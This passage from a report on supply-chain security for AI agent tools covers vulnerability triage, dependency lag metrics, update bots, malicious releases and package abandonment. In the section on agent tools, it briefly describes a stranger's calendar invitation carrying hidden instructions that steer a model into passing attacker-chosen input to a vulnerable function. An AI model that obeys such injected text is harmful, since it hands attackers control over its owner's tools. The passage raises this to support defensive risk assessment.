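Even a correct call graph doesn't show whether an attack is possible. *SCARVA* gives the example of MongoDB, a database program that includes a vulnerable copy of the compression library Brotli. The flawed code is reachable, but MongoDB's default settings never select it.

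### VEX statements and package A

A supplier can spare each user of a program from repeating this analysis by publishing the result in Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a machine-readable format for declaring whether a known vulnerability affects a product. If the product is not affected, the supplier can give a reason, for example that the program never executes the vulnerable code. A scanner that supports VEX can then hide the alert or move it down the list.

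A VEX statement is only as reliable as the supplier's analysis, and suppliers have an interest in finding that their products are not affected. It can also go out of date, because the next version of the product may call a vulnerable function that the last one did not. Most MCP servers belong to individuals, many of whom may never write a VEX statement.

Package A was at the top of the calendar server's list because it was the scanner's only match. These methods move it to the bottom. Suppose its flaw is not in KEV and has an EPSS score of 0.002. The call graph contains no path to the flawed function, so the server's developer could publish a VEX statement that the flaw does not affect the server. The owner could then wait until the next routine update to upgrade the package.

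The owner might as well upgrade, since moving from 2.1.0 to 2.3.0 may take a few minutes, less time than a careful check of the call graph. Setting priorities saves the most effort when a fix is difficult, such as when another dependency is incompatible with the new version. Packages B and C have no advisories, so none of these methods applies to them.

### How many real flaws the filter misses

In *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) compared scanners with human experts. They searched popular GitHub projects for proposed changes that mentioned a CVE and altered a file listing dependencies. Five people with experience in software engineering and security then spent about half an hour per case working out whether the flaw affected the project. This produced 75 cases in Go, Python and Java.

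The flaw affected the project in only 22 of the 75 cases (29.3%). In 38 of the others, the project could not reach the vulnerable code. This supports the claim that most alerts are noise, but the cases come from large, well-known projects and may not represent alerts in general.

The researchers could test reachability analysis only on the 30 Go cases, because other languages lack reliable records of which functions are vulnerable. They ran Google's OSV-Scanner with and without its reachability mode, as well as govulncheck, the Go developers' own tool. Converting their percentages into counts gives these results.

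| Method | Alerts | Real flaws found | False alarms | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner, versions only | 29 | 7 | 22 | 0 |
| OSV-Scanner with reachability | 21 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| govulncheck | 9 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Reachability analysis removed eight alerts, seven false and one real. This cut alerts by 28%, far less than the 74.4% that Zhou and colleagues found for the same language. The difference may come from the choice of cases. Zhou and colleagues analysed everything a scanner reported, while the cases here were flaws that someone had thought worth a proposed change.

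One in eight of the alerts the filter discarded was real, compared with two in seven of those it kept. The filter therefore helped prioritize the alerts, but the discarded ones could not safely be ignored. The sample contained only seven real flaws, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

Govulncheck did poorly for a different reason. It has to build a project before analysing it, and it finished only 19 of the 30 cases. Judging from the published percentages, four of its five misses were in projects it could not finish. An owner who sees no alert from such a tool should first check that the analysis finished.

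The experts' labels are not perfect either. When all five people labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They resolved their differences by discussion, but a single developer writing a VEX statement may have no one to discuss the case with.

### Why agent tools are harder to judge

Many agent tools are written in JavaScript or Python, where a program can decide while running which function to call. An MCP server does this whenever it receives a tool's name as text and looks up the matching function. An analyser can handle that case by treating every tool as an entry point. The analysis is much harder when a dependency loads a plug-in named in a settings file or picks a function according to the data it receives. The analyser must either assume that the program could call almost any function,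 which brings back the false alarms, or ignore the call and risk missing a real flaw.

*VEX-Bench* has no JavaScript cases and tested reachability only in Go, so the miss rate for typical MCP servers may be higher than the one it reports. The 94% figure for VulTracer does come from npm, but it measures the share of false alarms removed, not the share of flaws missed.

The model also creates a problem because it chooses the arguments for each tool call. Suppose the calendar server passes event titles to a function that is dangerous only when a title contains a certain pattern. In an ordinary calendar program, the owner types the titles, so a developer could reasonably conclude that no attacker controls them. But an agent might read an invitation from a stranger and copy its title into a new event, which would let the stranger supply the input to the same function. The invitation could also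 contain hidden instructions telling the model exactly what to write.

This weakens some reasons for dismissing an alert more than others. One standard reason in VEX is that an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code. For an agent tool, that claim needs to be rechecked on the assumption that every argument is hostile. But if the program has no path to a function, the model's choice of arguments makes no difference. Package A's low ranking is therefore fairly safe, as long as its developer has not overlooked a call determined at runtime.

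CISA's question about public exposure can also mislead the owner of an agent. Anyone who can send the owner an invitation may be able to get text into a calendar server through the model, even if the server runs on a laptop and accepts no connections from the internet. It is safer to count a tool as exposed if the agent that uses it reads emails, web pages or other material from strangers.

### Exploits written by AI

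EPSS is trained on past attacks, most of which happened when writing a working exploit required a skilled person's time. Attackers had little reason to spend that time on a package with few users. If AI makes exploits quick and easy to write, attackers may start to target flaws that EPSS scores as unlikely to be exploited, including flaws in obscure agent tools.

Exploitation may be increasing. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit critical flaws. AI may also distort the forecasts in another way. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that fake AI-written exploits are now common for prominent vulnerabilities. EPSS takes published exploit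 code into account, so fakes could raise the scores of flaws that nobody has managed to attack.

Defenders of forecasting can point out that the share of vulnerabilities being exploited has not risen. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers have exploited only 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI. A VulnCheck researcher told him that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it helped them attack. EPSS can also adapt, because FIRST updates the scores daily and retrains the model regularly. Reachability analysis doesn't depend on past attacks, because an exploit can't use code that the program never runs.

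These are good replies, but the 1% figure covers recently discovered flaws, which attackers have had little time to use. Daily updates may also come too late for the first victims, since 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Forecasts are still a sensible way to decide what to patch first, but they are a much weaker reason to leave a flaw in place indefinitely.

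### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

European law also separates exploitable vulnerabilities from the rest. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It prohibits manufacturers from placing products on the market with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. A manufacturer could therefore sell a product that contains package A if attackers could not reach the flaw.

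The Act also requires manufacturers to take due care that third-party components, including open-source packages, do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in the product. It must also draw up an SBOM that covers at least the direct dependencies. That minimum is low for agent tools, because many known flaws are in transitive dependencies.

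Those duties do not apply yet. According to Jones Day (2026), most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, and the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents applies from 11 September 2026. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a government page updated on 11 September 2026, still gave December 2027 for the technical rules. The European Commission published non-binding guidance in July 2026.

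A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that the duty covers any such vulnerability "contained in" the product, which would include one in a dependency. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems, but Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that a customer's complaint or a media report can trigger the reporting deadlines, even after support for the product has ended.

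Introducing malicious code into a product can count as a severe incident, according to TechTarget. A company whose agent application shipped with a compromised package like LiteLLM 1.82.8 might have to report the incident, even though the package had no vulnerability in the usual sense. The Act does not cover an individual who gives away an MCP server without a commercial purpose, but a company that sells an application containing that server takes on the Act's duties for it.

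## Keep every dependency up to date

Patching in response to advisories works only after someone has published an advisory. Many developers therefore try to keep every dependency at or near its newest version, even if nobody has reported a flaw in the old one.

Maintainers often release a security fix weeks before the advisory, and sometimes no advisory follows. People who update regularly get these fixes without having to know about them. Regular updates also make an urgent fix easier to install, because there are few other changes to test. An owner who is three years behind may have to rewrite code on the day that attackers start using a flaw.

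Whether dependencies are up to date is also easy to measure, because registries record when each version came out. *No Vulnerability Data, No Problem* (2024) studied 163,207 packages from npm, PyPI and Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language. It could measure how quickly developers replaced vulnerable dependencies for only 22,513 of the packages (14%), because the others lacked vulnerability data. Most MCP servers lack such data too, since nobody has published an advisory about them.

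### Technical lag and libyears

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues introduced the term technical lag in 2017. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026) explains that the name distinguishes it from technical debt, which comes from deliberate shortcuts in a program's design. Lag can appear without any shortcuts, when developers leave a program alone while other people keep improving the packages it uses.

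According to *MALTA* (2026), measuring lag requires a "gold standard" to compare the installed version with, and a function that turns the difference into a number. The standard is usually the newest version, but an owner who cares most about stability could choose the newest long-term support version.

The simplest function is the time between two release dates, which Cox, Bouwers and colleagues, in *Measuring Dependency Freshness in Software Systems*, proposed in 2015. Adding up these gaps gives a total in libyears, where "lib" is short for library:

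libyears = Σ (release date of the newest version − release date of the installed version)

with each difference in years. In the calendar server, the installed version of package A came out 25 months ago and the newest version one month ago, so A is 24 months, or 2.0 libyears, behind. Packages B and C are already at their newest versions and add nothing. The server's total is 2.0 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 libyears.

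Upgrading A only to 2.3.0 would leave some lag. Upgrading it to 2.6.0 would bring the total lag to zero, even though the server would still contain a package nobody has touched for five years and another that has been public for six hours. Lag can't grow once a package's maintainers stop releasing versions, so an abandoned package looks permanently up to date.

The total can also jump when the server hasn't changed. If B's maintainer released a small correction tomorrow, B would go from 0 to 5 libyears and the server from 2.0 to 7.0. Cox and colleagues found a real case in commons-logging, a Java package that had no release between November 2007 and March 2013. When the 2013 release came out, anyone using the 2007 version went from no lag to more than five years of lag in a day.

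Singlebrook, a software company, tries to keep its clients' applications below 10 libyears and regularly takes over projects that are more than 100 libyears behind. A fixed limit is hard to apply to agent tools because the total rises with the number of packages. A server with 77 packages, each only six weeks behind, would have a total of almost 9 libyears. *Libyears*, a definition from CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of open-source health, therefore also allows the mean or median. The calendar server's mean is 0.67, but its median is zero, which hides the only package that is behind.

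Counting releases instead of years avoids the commons-logging problem but penalises packages that release often. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, had more than 140 versions in 2024. At that rate, a program one month behind would have missed about 12 releases.

### Version ranges and update bots

How a developer specifies a dependency partly determines whether it stays current. In *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025) distinguish pinning, which means naming one exact version, from floating, which means accepting a range. Ranges usually rely on semantic versioning, a convention that gives each version number a major, minor and patch part, which in 2.6.0 are 2, 6 and 0. Developers are supposed to raise the major number when a change could break programs that use the package, and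 the minor or patch number when it should not.

In npm, the range `^2.1.0` accepts any version from 2.1.0 up to but not including 3.0.0. If the calendar server's developer had specified this range for package A, a fresh installation could use 2.6.0 without anyone editing `package.json`, unless a lockfile held the package at 2.1.0.

Estimates of how many dependencies are out of date differ widely. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* cites research in which one in four npm dependencies was behind, while Cox and colleagues found that 83% were behind in the Java systems they studied. This is probably partly because npm uses version ranges by default, while Maven projects normally pin exact versions. The samples also differ, since the npm figure comes from published packages and the Java figure from companies' private systems.

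Developers who pin their dependencies often use a bot to propose updates. The best known is GitHub's Dependabot, which offers two kinds of update. For version updates, Dependabot checks the registry on a schedule set in a configuration file. When it finds a newer version, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. The project's automated tests run on the proposal, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Security updates work the same way, except that Dependabot opens the pull request only if the installed version has a published vulnerability.

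*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without such tools. Developers merged only about a third of those requests. They worried mainly about changes that break the program, updates whose effects were hard to understand, and the work of adapting their code.

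A bot works on a code repository, so it doesn't directly update a server that an owner starts with `npx` or `uvx`. The server's developer has to merge the update and publish a new release, and the owner has to install it. An owner who doesn't want to depend on the developer could keep the server and its lockfile in their own repository and run a bot there.

### Are outdated systems less secure?

Cox and colleagues at the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that assesses software, studied 75 of its clients' Java systems. They found that 64.1% of the dependencies were more than a year behind. They gave each system one to five stars based on how many releases its dependencies had missed, then checked 71 of the systems for dependencies with known vulnerabilities.

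Of the 32 outdated systems (those with one or two stars), 17 had a vulnerable dependency (53%). Of the 39 with three or more stars, 8 did (21%). The outdated systems were therefore about 2.6 times as likely to have one. The paper describes them as more than four times as likely because it compares odds rather than percentages.

Even this ratio may be too high, because the researchers chose the dividing line after seeing where the results changed. The pattern also isn't consistent, since only two of the six systems with one star had a vulnerable dependency. The researchers did not claim that lag caused the vulnerabilities. Older versions have been public for longer, so people have had more time to find and report their flaws. The study's star ratings counted releases because the researchers thought counting time was unfair to mature packages, yet the study is often cited in support of libyears,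 which measure time.

Vikram and colleagues studied what updating would have changed in projects that used any of the 500 most popular Maven libraries. Over 60% of the projects had an outdated version even though a newer one with the same major number was available when the project was released. Moving to the newest such version would have reduced known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and introduced new ones in 3%.

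Updating was therefore much more likely to help than to harm, but at least 87% of the updates would have made no difference to known vulnerabilities. The 3% figure is probably a little low, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer versions. The researchers reduced this problem by using data from May 2023, which gave people about a year and a half to examine even the newest versions.

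### How fixes reach the projects that need them

The most detailed evidence for routine updating comes from *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 832 vulnerabilities in Maven libraries from the original fix to the projects that used those libraries. It counted one exposure pair each time a vulnerability affected a project through a library, for a total of 44,450. The median vulnerability reached 9 projects, the most widespread reached 4,386, and the top 10% produced 72.1% of the pairs.

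The maintainers fixed 361 of the 832 flaws (43%) silently, with no public link between the code change and a report or discussion of the vulnerability. Security guidelines encourage this because an announcement could help attackers before users have a fixed version. But users can't tell a release that contains a silent fix from an ordinary one.

Hasan and colleagues could establish the full order of events for 593 of the flaws. In about 82% of cases, the repaired version came out before the flaw appeared in the NVD, and this held for silent and open fixes alike. Someone who updated promptly could have had the repair before attackers could learn of the flaw from the NVD. In the other 18%, the flaw appeared in the NVD before users had a repaired version to install. The typical wait for high-severity flaws was about two months, and no updating policy could have shortened it.

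Most projects missed the chance to update early. In 85.3% of the 1,677 exposure pairs with a known update date, the project installed the repaired version only after the NVD entry appeared. The median delay in those cases was 88 days after the entry. When maintainers had fixed the flaw silently and released the repair before the NVD entry, the share of late updates was 88.3%.

Publishing the vulnerability did not seem to prompt many updates either. Of 171 sampled pull requests and issues (discussion threads) connected with the updates, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. In the most common sequence of events, someone proposed the update a median of 105 days after the NVD entry and the project adopted it the same day, so the work of updating apparently did not cause the delay in these projects.

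Hasan and colleagues then compared projects by how they were using Dependabot when they updated. The delay in this table is the time between the fixed version's release and the project's adoption of it.

| Dependabot use | Updates | Median delay | More than 30 days | More than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 993 | 110.6 days | 71.6% | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 63.8% | 46.9% |
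| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 42.3% | 31.0% |

The difference is probably because version updates start when the new release appears, while security updates wait for an advisory. This is a good reason for anyone who wants fixes quickly to turn on version updates, even if security updates are already on.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Developers who set up version updates probably pay more attention to maintenance in general, and might have updated sooner even without a bot. The researchers also inferred the use of security updates from old pull requests, so some projects may be in the wrong group. The 1,677 dated updates are only 3.8% of the exposure pairs. Projects that never installed the repair have no delay to measure, so the typical delay across all projects could be much longer.

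The study may also understate the benefit of keeping dependencies up to date, because it covers only flaws that eventually received a CVE identifier. It leaves out fixes for flaws that never received one, which users would get only through routine updates.

### How outdated agent tools are

The large studies of MCP servers have not reported the technical lag of the servers' dependencies. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) now provides data for a partial measurement, with 662,693 declared dependencies and their version constraints from 78,302 likely server projects. For an exact pin, a researcher could calculate the lag from release dates. A range such as `^2.1.0` doesn't show which version a user has, so measuring its lag would require installing the server.

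Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, counts 450 Dependabot pull requests in the protocol's official repositories and lists only 34 as merged. The low merge count may not indicate neglect, because Dependabot closes a pull request when a newer one replaces it, and maintainers can also update packages by hand.

The evidence is better for agent skills. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public registry for them. They could determine dependency versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these (49.6%) used a version with a known vulnerability.

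Many of these skills were outdated from the start. In 78.3% of the vulnerable ones, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. The figure is 57.1% when counting only versions that the authors had pinned. A fixed version almost always existed by then. Some authors had copied a list of everything installed on their own computer, and one such list appeared in 40 skills. Language models may add to the problem when they write the code. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that the library versions they choose are typically 9 to 31 months behind, depending on the model.

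Six months later, Li and colleagues checked again. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could follow, although 55% of the vulnerable skills had a new version by then. A recent release of a skill is therefore poor evidence that its author has updated the packages inside it.

The consequences may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

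### Updates that break things

The oldest objection to constant updating is that new versions break working software. Semantic versioning is supposed to prevent this, but nothing enforces it. Tanaka and colleagues cite two studies that found breaking changes in minor and patch releases of Maven packages. New releases can also conflict with a project's existing dependencies, which *When Agents Fail* reports happens often with agent libraries.

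Updating an MCP server can also change the tools the model sees. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and recent versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. A model that reads the new definitions may adapt, but a skill or an owner's approval rule that refers to a tool by its old name could fail.

Good tests make updates safer, but a small server may have few or none. Vikram and colleagues tried borrowing tests from other projects that use the same package. On average, tests from five other projects covered almost twice as much of the package's code as tests from one. The method could offer at least five passing sets of tests to over 3,000 projects that needed a security update, about 15% of the total. Most of the others would still rely mainly on their own tests.

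### How updating spreads malicious releases

The more serious objection is that a system that installs new versions quickly also installs malicious releases quickly. On 31 March 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, somebody used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests. Those versions installed another package that gave attackers remote control of the computer. A project whose accepted version range included the malicious releases could have installed them without anyone choosing to update.

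Bots can have the same effect. In research cited by Tanaka and colleagues, 56.2% of the schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily, and other automated programs merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests. Automated tests offer little protection because they normally check whether a program still works, and malicious code can copy the owner's keys without breaking the program.

The more often a project checks for updates, the more likely it is to pick up a malicious release before it is removed. According to PyPI, the malicious LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. A bot that checked once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance of finding one, and a bot that checked once a week about 1.5%. A server that starts in a new container every hour and always installs the newest version would almost certainly have installed one.

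Pinning gives less protection than it seems to, because it controls only the versions of a project's direct dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm, concludes that pinning largely fails to keep out malicious updates and leaves developers with outdated and conflicting packages to manage. A lockfile also pins the transitive versions, but only for its own project. Many developers now update routinely but wait out a cooldown before installing each new release, so that others have time to discover whether it is malicious.

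## Choose projects that are well maintained

Patching and updating depend on someone publishing a fixed version. If a researcher finds a flaw in a package that nobody maintains, scanners will soon report it, but there will be no fixed version to install. The tool's owner would have to write a fix, find a copy that someone else maintains, or replace the package, possibly while attackers are already using the flaw. Checking who maintains a package before depending on it is easier.

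In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty call lag "resolvable" if an owner can end it by updating, and "terminal" if there is no update path. In the calendar server, package A's lag is resolvable, while a flaw in package B might never be fixed.

### Archived, deprecated and silent packages

Some maintainers announce that they have stopped maintaining a project. Since 2017, they have been able to archive a GitHub repository, which makes it read-only and adds a banner. They can also mark an npm package as deprecated or put a notice in the README. These announcements are the most reliable signs of abandonment because they come from the people who made the decision. But many maintainers stop without saying so.

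*Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues) looked for both kinds of abandonment among 28,100 widely used packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. It counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had posted a notice saying so, or if two or more years of regular work (at least ten events a year, such as commits and comments) were followed by two years with none. During those six years, 4,108 packages (15%) became abandoned. They had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the rest, so popularity gives little assurance that a package will stay maintained.

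The true share is probably higher. The researchers left out 7,124 packages that never had more than ten events in a year, because they could not tell whether these were abandoned or just quiet. The rule also needs two years of data on either side, so it could detect silent abandonment only in the middle two years.

A looser definition of abandonment gives a very different estimate. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) classed about 496,000 of 801,000 npm packages (62%) as abandoned, but noted that this was likely an overestimate because some tiny packages are simply finished. It also counted every npm package, including many that hardly anyone uses. For Java, *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) also found that abandonment was common.

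Whether Package B counts as abandoned depends on the definition. It has gone five years without a commit, which is longer than Miller and colleagues require, but they would count it as abandoned only if it had been active for two years before that. If its author wrote it in a weekend and never needed to change it, it would not be in their sample.

Few developers react when a dependency is abandoned. Miller and colleagues followed 2,288 active projects that depended directly on an abandoned package, and only 419 (18%) ever removed it, taking 13.5 months on average. By comparison, 44% of projects in a similar sample installed a security patch. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package if its maintainers had posted a notice, which suggests that some developers without a notice didn't know the package was abandoned.

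### The bus factor

A project can be active and still depend on one person. Its bus factor, also called the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated the bus factor of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. Their program works out who knows each file best, based on who created it and who has made the most changes. The bus factor is the size of the smallest group of people who together know at least half the files best. It was one in 57% of projects and two in another 25%.

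The researchers then looked for projects that had lost this whole group, counting a developer as gone if their last commit was at least a year older than the project's newest. This had happened to 315 projects (16%). New core developers took over 128 of them (41%), usually just one person per project. The other 187 projects, about a tenth of the sample, had not recovered. The researchers had already removed projects that described themselves as unmaintained, so the real losses were greater.

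A year without a commit also doesn't prove that a developer has left. When the researchers tested that threshold, 18% of core developers had at some point gone more than a year without committing and then come back.

A bus factor of one is a fairly weak warning by itself. Projects with a single core developer made up 57% of the sample and accounted for 66% of the losses, so their risk was only somewhat higher. An owner who avoided them all would also rule out more than half of popular open-source software.

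### OpenSSF Scorecard

Scorecard, the best-known tool for assessing how a project is run, automatically examines the project's repository. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a group sponsored by the Linux Foundation, introduced it in 2020. OpenSSF uses it to scan a million important projects every week and publishes the results, and anyone can run the tool on other projects.

Scorecard has 18 standard checks, each scored from 0 to 10. OpenSSF weights each check by how serious it considers the risk.

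| Risk | Weight | What the checks look for |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | No dangerous patterns in the project's automated workflows |
| High | 7.5 | No compiled programs among the source files; protected branches; code review; a tool that proposes dependency updates; recent maintenance; signed releases; restricted access tokens; no unfixed known vulnerabilities |
| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing (testing with random input); automated packaging; pinned dependencies; code analysis tools; a security policy |
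| Low | 2.5 | Automated tests; a best-practices badge; contributors from several organisations; a licence |

The overall score is the weighted average

score = Σ (weight × check score) / Σ weight

The check that matters most here is called Maintained. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories*, give its formula as

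Maintained = min(10, 10 × (commits + issue activity) / (90/7))

The formula counts commits and issue activity from the last 90 days. Issue activity means issues and comments from the project's own members. The divisor is the number of weeks in the period, about 12.9, so an average of one action a week earns the full 10 points. A project with two commits and no issue activity scores 10 × 2/12.9 ≈ 1.6, which OpenSSF's sample report shows as 1. Archived projects get 0, and so do projects less than 90 days old, which OpenSSF considers too new to judge.

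Package B would score 0 unless its maintainer still answers issues. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite research in which 75.9% of npm and PyPI packages scored 0.

The overall score can hide this result almost completely. The 18 weights add up to 105, and Maintained accounts for 7.5 of that total. A project with full marks on everything else and 0 for maintenance would still score 10 × 97.5/105 ≈ 9.3. OpenSSF warns that an aggregate score doesn't show what a project does or fails to do, and that scores change as the checks change. Its sample report gives a total of 7.9, but applying the current weights to the same results gives 5.4, presumably because the sample is old. The Maintained check itself, or whether the repository is archived, is a better guide to whether a package still has a maintainer.

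The OpenSSF check for contributors from several organisations is loosely related to the bus factor. A project gets full marks if people from at least three companies each made five or more of the last 30 commits. The check takes each person's company from their GitHub profile, where people can enter anything.

Maintained also describes only the past three months. Tsakpinis and colleagues tried to forecast it up to six months ahead for 3,220 repositories behind the most central PyPI packages. Their models predicted whether maintenance would be low, moderate or high with over 95% accuracy. This is less impressive if most projects stay at the same level from month to month, because a forecast of no change would usually be right too. An owner most needs to foresee the rare cases in which a busy project suddenly stops.

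### The MALTA score

MALTA (Maintenance-Aware Lag and Technical Abandonment), a system Panter and Eisty published in March 2026, uses a longer history. It compares a 24-month baseline period with the 18 months that follow, and combines three scores between 0 and 1.

The activity score measures whether work on the project has slowed down and how recently anyone did any:

activity = min(1, *D*) × e^(−*t*/180)

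*D* is the rate of commits in the later period divided by the rate in the baseline, and *t* is the number of days since the last commit. Merges and documentation-only changes don't count. If a project went from two commits a month to one, and its last commit was 90 days ago, its activity score is 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.30. If there were no commits in either period, *D* is 0. If there were commits only in the later period, *D* is 1.

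The responsiveness score measures how maintainers deal with other people's pull requests:

responsiveness = *r* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*)

In this formula, *r* is the share of the later period's pull requests that the maintainers merged or closed, *d* is the median time they took, and *s* is the median age of the requests still open. Both times are expressed as fractions of 180 days and capped at 1. If maintainers merged or closed eight of ten requests in a median of 18 days and left two open for 90 days, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. The age of the two open requests halves the score. If there were no pull requests, the score is undefined.

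The metadata score averages four numbers based on the repository's stars, forks (copies), watchers and open issues. Each number is on a logarithmic scale that reaches 1 at the 95th percentile, so a very famous project gains little over a well-known one. Open issues count against the project. If the repository is archived, MALTA multiplies the result by 0.3.

The final score is

0.55 × activity + 0.35 × responsiveness + 0.10 × metadata

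multiplied by 100. If responsiveness is undefined, MALTA leaves it out and divides by the remaining weights, 0.65. The exception is an archived repository, which gets 0 for responsiveness instead. A score of 80 or more means sustained maintenance, 60 to 79 stable, 40 to 59 declining, 20 to 39 probable abandonment, and less than 20 effective abandonment. Panter and Eisty treat anything below 40 as high risk and anything from 60 up as low risk.

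Package B had no commits in either period, so its activity score is 0. Suppose that it also had no pull requests and has a metadata score of 0.4. Its final score is

(0.55 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.4) / 0.65 = 0.04 / 0.65 ≈ 0.06

or 6 out of 100, which is effective abandonment. More stars would not help much. Even a perfect metadata score would give only 15, so every package without commits or pull requests for three and a half years ends up in the lowest band, whether it is neglected or finished.

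### MALTA's results for Debian packages

Panter and Eisty tested MALTA on 11,047 Debian Linux packages whose original projects are on GitHub. They first checked whether it could separate active packages from declining ones, using labels based on how the packages' version numbers had changed. It achieved an AUC of 0.783, meaning that a randomly chosen active package would score higher than a randomly chosen declining one 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

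The activity score alone did slightly better, at 0.803, while responsiveness scored only 0.550. The researchers also tested whether MALTA could identify archived repositories without the archive flag. It scored 0.686, again below the 0.743 for activity alone. So for an owner with a few packages to check, the commit history is about as informative as the full formula. However, neither test targeted projects whose maintainers keep committing but ignore everyone else, which is where responsiveness should help most.

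Of the 9,918 packages that seemed up to date and so counted as low risk by version lag, MALTA rated 6,167 (62.2%) as high risk. Half of those 6,167 had gone at least 1,067 days without a commit, and 9.8% were archived. Panter and Eisty conclude that version lag systematically misses abandoned packages.

That conclusion is sound, but the percentage is easy to misread. The study measured version lag by how far a package's version number moved between two Debian releases, so a project that published nothing new automatically counted as low risk. MALTA also rated 57.7% of the whole sample as high risk, barely less than the 62.2%. The comparison shows that low version lag is almost useless as a sign of maintenance, not that up-to-date packages are unusually likely to be abandoned.

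The study may also overcount abandoned packages. The researchers had no earlier commit history for 3,056 packages (27.7%) and treated these as if nobody had worked on them for ten years. Some projects keep only a copy on GitHub and do their real work elsewhere. Of the up-to-date packages that MALTA rated as high risk, 23.2% had received a commit within the past year. The study also did not test whether packages with low scores have more vulnerabilities.

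### Finished software and superficial activity

The main objection to all these measures is that good software can be finished. OpenSSF gives the example of a library that checks whether a number is even, which would need no changes unless the programming language changed. In its documentation, OpenSSF therefore treats a low Maintained score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem.

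For package B, the most useful evidence would be what happened the last time somebody reported a problem. A maintainer who hasn't changed the code in five years but answers a bug report within a week is still looking after the package. If one person had proposed a change to B and the maintainer had closed it after 18 days, responsiveness would be 0.9 and the final MALTA score would rise from 6 to about 36, assuming that no other requests were open. For comparison, *What About Our Bug?* examines 500 of the npm packages that other packages depend on most and reports that maintainers of the median project responded to 70% of bug reports.

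If nobody answers, the owner has to decide how much that matters. *Designing Abandabot*, based on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, found four main considerations: how deeply the package is built into the project, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. The calendar server's developer could probably keep B if it only formats dates. If B reads invitations from strangers, a future flaw would be much more serious, so replacing B now would make sense.

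Conversely, a project can be active without being well maintained. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes a "burnout plateau", in which a tired maintainer still merges typo corrections and routine dependency updates but leaves anything that needs a design decision or serious debugging open indefinitely. Such a project can look active for years, and it could get full marks for Maintained while a difficult security report goes unanswered.

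Anyone who wants a good score can also create activity to get one. Thirteen trivial commits in one afternoon are enough for full marks on the Maintained check, because the formula counts the total and doesn't require regular work. The same person can then approve the changes from a second account, a weakness OpenSSF acknowledges in its code review check. The check doesn't count reviews by AI, because they provide no assurance that a second person understands the code.

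### The XZ Utils backdoor

The most serious objection to this advice is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that almost every Linux system includes. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. The following year, several accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Investigators now suspect that these accounts were part of the attack. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

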